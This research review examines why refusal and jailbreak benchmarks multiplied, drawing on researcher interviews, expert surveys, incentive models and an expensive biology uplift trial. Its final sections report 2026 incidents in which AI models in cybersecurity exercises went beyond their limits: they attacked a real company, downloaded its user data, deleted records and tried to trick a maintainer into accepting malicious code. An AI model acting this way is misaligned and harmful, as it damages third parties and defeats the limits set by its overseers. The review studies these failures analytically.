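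## Interviews, surveys and essays by researchers

The most direct way to find out why researchers build safety tests is to ask them. Several teams have interviewed people who make or use AI benchmarks, and others have asked experts which safety problems deserve the most work. But few of the interviews focused on refusal, and most took place after refusal benchmarks had multiplied, when people could have forgotten their original reasons or thought of better ones.

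### Benchmark developers

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026, for about an hour each. Four worked in industry and one in academia. The developers had experience measuring things like bias, toxicity and harm to mental health, which are quite different from a model's refusal of criminal requests.

The developers thought benchmarks should measure progress and let people compare models, and one hoped people would also use them to hold companies to account. But they weren't sure whether anyone used theirs in these ways, or at all. One had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but lost the incentive when he got no feedback.

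Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiration date for each dataset he published, because he expected models to train on the prompts as soon as they were public. The other four had no plans to update theirs, usually citing weak incentives and the time and money it would take.

This fits the claim about rewards fairly well, because a developer who gets a publication for a new benchmark and nothing for repairing it has a reason to move on to another. But the interviews don't show that anyone chose a subject in order to publish. Li and colleagues mostly asked how benchmarks stay valid as the world changes.

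The participants from industry said their companies relied on internal evaluations, which drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, rather than on published benchmarks. One of them thought that corporations often develop and publicize safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", because a good score lets a company say its product is fine. He had more than ten years' experience with evaluations, but he was describing other people's motives. The study is also very small, and most participants came from the researchers' own contacts or answered posts on social media. It can show that some developers hold such opinions, but not how common they are.

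The academic participant explained why some harms take so much work to measure. Even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harmful in conversations about mental health, so he had to organize training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labeling. People agree much more easily on whether a model refused. Wang and colleagues gave much the same reason for limiting Do-Not-Answer to questions that a model should decline.

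For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, a category in which the paper includes AdvBench and HarmBench. The interviewees' reported motives ranged from seeing jailbreaks that people were already using to filling technical or regulatory gaps. A jailbreak in use is evidence of a real failure, so at least some interviewees had a reason to build a test that was unrelated to cost.

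The same researchers argue, mainly from earlier literature, that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulatory compliance or publicly controversial. Refusal fits all three descriptions, so this explanation is more plausible than ease of measurement alone. They don't list easy publication as a motive, but few people would volunteer that as their reason.

Public interest in jailbreaks also started outside academic conferences. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), which draws on 28 interviews with people who deliberately got language models to produce forbidden content, describes users sharing screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit after ChatGPT's release. It notes that formal red teams for language models barely existed when the interviews took place. Academics who wrote lists of harmful requests in 2023 were therefore studying a failure that many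 people had already seen.

Pressure to save money isn't specific to refusal benchmarks. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford interviewed people who create machine-learning datasets of all kinds. Two of the four main challenges they identified were limited resources and a reliance on shortcuts for compiling datasets and checking their quality. This helps explain why a team would have a language model write its prompts, but it would probably have taken shortcuts on any other subject too.

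### Benchmark users

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. The interviews took place in September 2024 and covered AI benchmarks in general.

Researchers depended on benchmarks the most. One team lead said a paper that "doesn't beat the benchmark" won't get published, and a PhD student said the goal in academia was to "push the number higher". People in product and policy used scores to compare models but usually wanted other evidence before making an important decision. A venture capitalist said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". A scientist who built internal safety tests said public benchmarks didn't suit his company because it had its own safety policy.

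These comments support the idea that academic rewards keep benchmarks in use, but they concern rewards for papers that report benchmark results. The same PhD student thought building a benchmark was a bad career move. He said a conference would more likely than not reject a benchmark paper because it didn't present a new method, so there was "no ROI on that for a PhD student".

The student was right that most benchmark papers get rejected, but so do most other papers, and in 2024 NeurIPS accepted both at nearly the same rate. His impression still matters, because a student who believes that conferences dislike benchmark papers won't write one as an easy route to publication. This is one student's opinion, and researchers who had already published several benchmarks might disagree, but it is direct testimony against the simplest version of the claim that publication incentives made benchmarks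 multiply.

Participants also disagreed that benchmarks are easy to build. The scientist with the internal safety tests complained that colleagues thought of the work as just putting together a dataset. Another researcher, who was developing medical benchmarks, gave a better reason to publish one, that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. Someone who thought refusal was the most important problem in AI safety could have built a benchmark for that reason.

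### Rando's complaint about jailbreak papers

*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando's essay for the 2025 ICLR conference, is about jailbreak papers, which far outnumber jailbreak benchmarks. Academic researchers probably use lists of harmful requests mainly for these papers.

In the full text on ICLR Blogposts, Rando accepts that the first jailbreak papers were valuable because they exposed weaknesses in safety training, but objects that researchers then began to compete for slightly higher success rates, as in the ImageNet contest. They typically take a method that already works on certain models, change it a little and report a gain of 5%. Rando sees little academic value in this and points out that researchers still test defenses with the original automated jailbreak that Zou and colleagues published, not with its slightly improved successors.

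A gain of five percentage points may not be real. On a list of 100 requests, it amounts to five responses, and in one of Mu's tests the JailbreakBench scorer's judgments differed from people's on about 15% of responses.

Rando wants jailbreak papers at major conferences to contribute more than another fictional scenario or encoding. A paper could break a defense that its makers claim is robust, find a new kind of vulnerability, or examine a new kind of product, such as an agent. Rando advises anyone without a strong case for a new jailbreak to work on something else.

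The essay records three replies from other researchers.

The first reply to Rando's essay is that people judge the impact of their own work badly and tend to believe their own paper is worth writing, so reviewers should help to decide. Rando agrees that this is a problem but still thinks that essays like this one encourage reflection. The reply also weakens the essay as evidence about motives, because researchers who sincerely believe their work matters can write unimportant papers without having chosen the topic for easy publication.

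Others defended incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on problems where they would make more difference. The disagreement is partly about training. A small jailbreak project is a manageable way for a student to learn the subject, and that is a legitimate reason to choose a cheap, measurable problem.

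The third reply is that systems really have become more robust. Rando accepts this but attributes most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many components, and says that every system has still been broken in some way. Newer results support the reply more strongly than the essay did. In 2026, for example, FAR.AI's attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But those are also closed products, so Rando's explanation could still be right, and other teams' attacks might still succeed.

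The comparison with ImageNet explains why so many papers used lists of harmful prompts, but not why researchers wrote dozens of new ones. ImageNet competitors all used the same dataset because they couldn't have compared scores otherwise, and a race for higher attack success rates would likewise keep everyone on AdvBench. Researchers needed some other reason to write new lists, such as the flaws in AdvBench or the chance to publish a replacement.

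In a later paper, *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complicate the argument about measurability. They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problems the same research community studied before. An attacker on an image classifier could change each pixel by only a small fixed amount, and succeeded if the program gave the wrong label. For jailbreaks, there is no formal definition of harmful content and no natural limit on what an attacker can try. Early papers used word lists to get around the lack of a definition, and later ones used LLM judges.

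These researchers moved from image classifiers to language models even though important problems with image classifiers remained unsolved and results for language models were harder to measure. Presumably they moved because language models mattered more or attracted more attention. They then chose crude but cheap measures. Measurability therefore seems to have influenced how they studied jailbreaks more than whether they studied them.

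The paper is not independent support for the essay, because Rando wrote the essay and co-wrote the paper. Rando also thanks two of the paper's other authors in the essay for their comments. All of them work on attacks and defenses, so they know the field well but also have strong opinions about which parts of it deserve attention.

### Where experts rank refusal

Surveys can reach more people than interviews and can measure a topic's importance separately from other reasons to work on it. The most relevant is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

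The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement.

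| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Tractability (number of raters) | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 2 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 5 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 14 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 51 |
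| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 59 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 3.60 (5) | 2.80 (5) | 62 |

The ranking has no separate entry for refusal. The nearest areas are defense against jailbreaks, ranked 51st, and limits on harmful tasks, ranked 62nd. Another close match, "Mitigating harmful outputs", didn't get enough ratings to appear. The raters leaned toward agreeing that progress on jailbreaks would prevent severe harm, but they rated tests for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities higher on both questions.

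The exact ranks mean very little with so few raters. If one person had rated jailbreak defense two points higher on each question, it would have risen from 51st to a tie for 21st. Respondents also chose the categories they knew, so many were probably rating their own fields. The survey was about solving problems, whereas a refusal benchmark only measures a problem. A benchmark on dangerous biology such as BioTIER could reasonably count toward the second-ranked area.

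Survey respondents rated decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) about the same as jailbreak defense on both questions. Both topics belong to agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety. But according to *Whose Safety?*, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the group of topics that includes robustness and defense grew to be the largest.

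Such different outcomes would be surprising if experts' views of importance and tractability decided how much work each topic got. One possible explanation is that a researcher can test a jailbreak on a real model in an afternoon and get a number, which isn't possible with most theories of rational agency. Other possible explanations are that chat models gave people who study attacks a product to work on, and that the robustness and defense group also covers other topics, some of which experts may rank highly. The 2020 figure probably represents only about six papers. The comparison therefore supports the claim about measurability only weakly.

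Expert rankings can also reflect the interests of the people who produce them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked projects using the judgments of more than 20 leaders and specialists. A specification for high-quality AI security red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. *AI Security Priorities* discloses this and states that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Independent reviewers also checked for bias. The ranking may still be right, but it deserves less weight than one produced by people with no commercial interest in the results.

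The paper also has separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems came first for importance, while an online hub of security resources came first for cost-effectiveness. So experts can recognize that the most important project isn't the most cost-effective one. Testing refusals isn't in the top ten for importance, but we can infer little from its absence because the paper is mainly about securing AI systems and infrastructure.

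Misuse itself ranks much higher than research on jailbreaks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. Asked which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks as one of the three, a larger share than for any other risk. Random choices would have produced 12.5%.

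The experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks in detail gave them, on average, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic safety measures, they estimated a chance of about 12%. They judged all these measures together, so the difference doesn't show how much refusal would help. Still, given these estimates, it is hard to argue that people who studied refusal to prevent misuse had picked a trivial problem.

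More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to produce *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also treats misuse as a leading concern but doesn't rank its priorities. For biological and chemical security, it calls for uplift studies, filters on training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The list, which isn't presented as complete, doesn't include refusal tests. The document warns that developers are releasing models with advanced biochemical capabilities and safeguards that users can consistently get around. This is a good reason to keep testing those safeguards, but it also explains why the contributors wanted protections that don't depend on a model refusing.

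## Theory and comparison cases: measurability against importance

Surveys can show which safety questions experts consider important, but not what researchers would have studied if refusal had been harder to measure. Theories of incentives help here because they predict what happens when institutions reward work that is easy to count. Comparing refusal with other safety questions, both cheap and expensive to test, gives a rough check on those predictions.

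### Rewarding one of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some parts of the job. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to their students' scores on tests of basic skills. The teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

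Something similar could happen to a safety researcher. Suppose someone enjoys two kinds of work and would spend 20 hours a week on each for a fixed salary. One is building refusal benchmarks, and the other is a harder question that rarely leads to a paper. Conferences then begin to reward benchmarks. If b and h are the weekly hours on benchmarks and on the harder question, the personal cost of the work might be:

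cost = ½b² + ½h² + k × b × h − m × (b + h)

Here m is how much the researcher enjoys working, and k is how much the two tasks compete for energy. Without a reward, a researcher with k = 0.5 and m = 30 spends 20 hours on each task. The table adds a reward of 9 units per benchmark hour. In its last row, work on each task makes the other easier (k = −0.5 and m = 10), perhaps because both need the same software.

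| Situation | Hours on benchmarks | Hours on the harder question | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Reward for benchmarks, tasks compete | 32 | 14 | 46 |
| Reward for benchmarks, tasks help each other | 32 | 26 | 58 |

When the tasks compete, the reward adds six hours of work in total, but the harder question loses six. That is a bad trade if an hour on the harder question is worth more than twice an hour on benchmarks. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for an employer who can't measure the second task at all. If measurement of the first task is exact, the rule is:

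best reward = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Each extra hour on the measured task takes d hours from the unmeasured one, and d is 0.5 in this example when the tasks compete. If an hour on the harder, unmeasured question is worth three times as much as an hour on the benchmark, the best reward is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the employer should slightly discourage benchmark work. If an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, even a tiny reward makes the worker abandon the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this extreme case to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage.

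The theory fits refusal research only if several assumptions hold. It assumes one employer who sets the pay and knows what each task is worth. Researchers answer to conferences, funders and employers with different priorities, and SafeBench's judges gave most of their prize money to subjects other than refusal. The theory also assumes that workers divide limited effort between tasks. If refusal benchmarks attracted people who would otherwise have worked outside safety, they took no effort away from harder safety questions. Not every benchmark author could have switched to those questions either, since a computer science student can't easily run a biology laboratory.

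The theory also concerns work that is hard to measure, and not all expensive work is. An uplift study produces a clear number but is expensive to run, so it needs a generous funder more than a better way to judge results.

### Methods that spread without intent

Researchers don't have to chase rewards for rewards to shape a field. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 honest labs that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Journals in the simulation publish new findings only when they are positive. Each lab has a certain power, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts a certain effort into being careful. Effort slows a lab down but reduces its false positives:

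chance of starting a study at each step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

The table applies these formulas to two labs, both with a power of 0.8. The careful lab has an effort of 75 and the quick lab has an effort of 15.

| | Careful lab | Quick lab |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per 100 time steps | 62 | 76 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
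| Papers published per 100 time steps | 8 | 20 |
| Share of those papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

The quick lab publishes about two and a half times as many papers. At each step of the simulation, an old lab closes and a new one copies the methods of a successful lab with small random changes. Effort therefore fell over time and false findings became more common, although no lab cheated or changed its methods on purpose. Effort still fell, but more slowly, when Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies repeats of earlier ones and penalized any lab whose finding failed to replicate by 100 times the value of a paper.

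In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report that an independent programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. The main conclusion still held. In the corrected version, quick repeats of old studies dominated for a while because they were easier to publish than new findings, but quick new studies later replaced them.

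A team that has a language model write its refusal prompts will usually finish before a team that recruits virologists to write them. If hiring committees count both papers equally and other researchers copy whoever publishes most, the quick method spreads. The field could fill up with quickly made benchmarks even if every author believed that refusal was the most important problem in AI safety. Interviews in which researchers describe good motives therefore don't count against this explanation, but that also makes the explanation harder to disprove.

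Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort raises a lab's output. The first condition doesn't fit benchmarks well, because a paper can be interesting whether models pass or fail, but the second plausibly does. A bigger problem is that the simulations ran for a million steps, about 10,000 times a lab's expected lifespan, whereas refusal benchmarks multiplied within two years of AdvBench. That is less time than most doctorates take, so supervisors can't have passed many methods down to students who then started their own labs. Copying successful papers directly is faster and could have spread more methods.

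The incentives don't apply equally to everyone. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) says that the process needs bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, and measures of success that people can exploit. Universities fit that description better than companies do, and companies also produced safety datasets on their own.

The simulation also predicts that methods will get worse. But scoring methods improved between 2023 and 2024, although many papers kept using AdvBench.

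Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, show that decline isn't inevitable. In their model, labs can use effort to choose better hypotheses as well as to test them more carefully. Careful research survived when effort could raise the share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25%, but it died out when every lab got the 25% share regardless of effort. Effort survived only where it led to more publishable results. By analogy, benchmark authors would take more care over what they measure if that made acceptance more likely, as the 2026 NeurIPS rules might.

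### Rival explanations

The attention to refusal can be explained without publication incentives. People could misuse ChatGPT as soon as it was public, and there is good reason to focus on a danger that already exists before dangers that depend on future systems.

Later events showed this worry was realistic. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These reports came too late to influence the first benchmarks, and Anthropic benefits from being seen to catch criminals. Still, the reports make it hard to dismiss the worry about misuse as a pretext for writing papers.

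Concern about misuse explains why researchers studied refusal better than it explains which prompts they chose. People who cared mainly about preventing harm would presumably have concentrated on requests where a refusal makes a difference. But the HarmBench team found answers through web searches to half of the AdvBench requests it sampled, and most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed do not account for the severity of harm.

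Developers also had a commercial reason to test refusals. A company that wants to release a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot will help with crimes, and whether the next version is better or worse. Such a company would have built refusal tests even if no conference had accepted papers about them. This explains developers' private tests well, but it is a weaker explanation for public ones, because developers reported results on so few of them.

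The strongest models of 2023 were closed products, so researchers outside the companies couldn't inspect their internal workings or training data. They could send a request and read the response, which is all that a refusal benchmark requires. This limited access explains why so many academics tested behavior instead of studying how training had produced it. The explanation partly overlaps with the one based on cost, since a question is expensive to answer without the necessary access. Limited access still left many other subjects open, such as flattery, which researchers could test through the same interface.

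Habit may have mattered as well. Researchers who had spent years attacking image classifiers were used to fixed test sets, success rates and contests between attacks and defenses. Others had collected toxic or biased text and trained classifiers to recognize it. Both groups could apply their tools to chatbots almost immediately. Habit explains the form of refusal benchmarks well, but it doesn't explain why they tested refusal, because the same tools would have produced a fixed list of questions on almost any subject.

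### Cheap and expensive questions

The table sorts several safety questions by cost and importance, and notes how much work each seems to have attracted.

| | Cheap to turn into a score | Expensive or difficult to turn into a score |
|---|---|---|
| Judged more important | Refusal of dangerous requests (dozens of benchmarks); model-written tests of power-seeking (apparently less work) | Laboratory uplift studies (few, and mostly tiny); behavior of agents on long tasks (mostly recent work) |
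| Judged less important | Small variations on known jailbreaks (many papers); refusal of requests that a web search can answer (many prompts) | Decision theory and embedded agency (a shrinking share of safety papers) |

The pattern of what people studied is closer to what cost alone would produce than to what importance alone would, though it matches neither exactly. Cost alone would fill the left column and leave the right one empty, while importance alone would fill the top row and leave the bottom one empty.

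The division into rows is rough. Misuse ranked first in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but jailbreak defense was in the lower half of the ranking by O'Brien and colleagues, so refusal could arguably go in either row. Tests of power-seeking are in the top row because a model that sought power could do enormous damage, not because of a survey result.

Those tests help check whether low cost was enough to make a subject popular. In 2022 Perez and colleagues had language models write tests of other models' behavior, including power-seeking and sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The tests needed no expert writers, and a program can grade multiple-choice answers without an LLM judge, so they were about as cheap as safety tests can be.

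Other researchers did study sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants on free-form questions, SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. There is no good count of follow-up work on sycophancy or power-seeking to compare with the count for refusal. But HELM Safety, which consists mostly of harmful requests, has no test of either, and Artificial Analysis left sycophancy and deception out of the first version of its index. If these choices reflect the field as a whole, low cost wasn't enough to make a subject popular.

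Greater concern about misuse may explain the difference, but so may the greater validity of refusal tests. A refusal test measures the behavior of interest directly, because a model that writes out dangerous instructions has already done the harmful thing. A multiple-choice question about power records only the model's answer about what it would do.

A model's description of itself can be a poor guide to what it does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior. Human raters and an LLM judge largely agreed on which models were guarded (a correlation of 0.63), but models' own ratings of their guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Models' ratings of their own wordiness barely predicted how many words they wrote. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral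 Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found an inconsistent relationship between models' self-reports and their behavior, with a negative relationship for several traits.

Neither study tested Perez and colleagues' questions, and both came years later. Still, researchers in 2023 could reasonably have suspected that a model's claims about power meant little. Refusal had the unusual advantage that a cheap test of it was also fairly direct. This supports a more careful version of the measurability explanation, in which researchers preferred questions they could answer convincingly at low cost.

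### An expensive study that went ahead

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift study of a kind that is usually too expensive to run. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

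The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $450,000, excluding laboratory space, supplies and staff, whereas grading a full set of SORRY-Bench responses cost $3.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and an analysis combining the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. However, the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

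Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An expensive study of an important question may therefore not produce a clear answer, which is another reason for a cautious funder or an ambitious student to prefer a prompt set.

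The results still showed that novices struggled in the laboratory while using the same generation of models that had outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks. Cheap tests couldn't have revealed this. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The findings apply to the models of mid-2025. Later models may help more, but finding out would require another trial.

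The study is evidence against the idea that researchers only do what is cheap. Its funders evidently thought the question was worth the cost. They included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and both had a representative on the study's advisory board. But Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies as rare, with no more than ten participants or only short tasks. If researchers had chosen topics by importance, we would expect more than one large trial of a danger that leading companies and governments had warned about for years.

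The trial is also relevant to the explanation based on access. Participants used ordinary commercial models with the safety classifiers switched off, which presumably required the developers' cooperation. An academic without that cooperation could have run a smaller study, but refusals might have hidden some of the help the models could give.

### Failures that a refusal test would miss

In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic assessed four such incidents involving its Claude models. The models had been given a fictional break-in exercise and told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In one incident, a model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

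Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its own tests, which it ran with internet access deliberately left on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

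A benchmark of single harmful requests would probably not reveal this problem. The testers had a legitimate reason to set the exercises, so refusing the exercises wasn't the right response. The harmful decisions came later in the runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours in the incidents Anthropic assessed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Asking the model directly therefore wouldn't have solved the problem either. Souly had earlier led the work on StrongREJECT, so at least one builder of refusal benchmarks went on to study a harder question. One career is weak evidence, but it fits the case in which measurable and less measurable work help each other.

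Refusals and similar safeguards remain relevant despite the incidents. Both organizations had run the models without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, and Anthropic concluded that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But AISI (2026) points out that companies increasingly use models for long, unsupervised tasks, where unintended actions matter even if no user wants to cause harm.

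Testing for such actions takes much more work. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It also built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how well those rates would apply in the real world, because the models always said, before doing harm, that the environment was simulated.

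AISI wrote in November 2025 that tests for misalignment were "still nascent" and posed "a significantly harder scientific problem" than capability tests. Cost also affects which benchmarks other researchers can check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* covered 39 safety benchmarks but left out any that needed human graders and, to limit computing, any that needed more than one exchange with the model.

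These failures support the measurability explanation for recent years more than for 2023. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't have worked on a break-in exercise for 34 hours, so researchers who tested refusals weren't ignoring an equally urgent problem. By 2026 agents were in wide use, and a field guided mainly by importance should have been moving towards testing them. The field had moved somewhat in that direction, but new rankings still started with refusal.

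### Observations that separate the explanations

Several of these observations fit one explanation better than another, but some of the most striking facts fit more than one.

| Observation | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift studies stayed rare and small until 2025 | Measurability |
| Many prompts asked for information that a web search could find | Measurability |
| Tests of recklessness in agents came after serious incidents | Measurability, although capable agents are recent |
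| Funders paid for a trial with 153 participants | Importance |
| Cheap tests of power-seeking apparently attracted less work than refusal tests | Importance, or doubts about what the tests measure |
| Growth sped up after ChatGPT's launch | Both: misuse became urgent as language models made prompts cheaper to write |
| Most benchmarks send fixed prompts and read the responses | Measurability, limited access and habits from earlier research |

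Researchers who cared only about importance would still write some refusal benchmarks before paying for a large trial. Suppose each benchmark costs $5,000, the first prevents 10 units of harm, and each later one prevents half as much as the one before. A trial costs $500,000 and prevents 100 units. The first benchmark prevents 2 units per $1,000, compared with 0.2 for the trial. The fourth prevents 0.25 per $1,000, still more than the trial, but the fifth prevents only 0.125. With these invented figures, researchers who wanted to prevent as much harm as possible would write four benchmarks and then save up for the trial.

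Real benchmarks don't lose value so steadily. One that covers a new danger, as BioTIER does, could be worth more than all the general lists before it. But the thirtieth general list of harmful requests would probably prevent much less harm than the first. The money is also spread across many teams. A hundred teams with $5,000 each could pay for the trial only by pooling their budgets, and they would then share one paper instead of each publishing their own.
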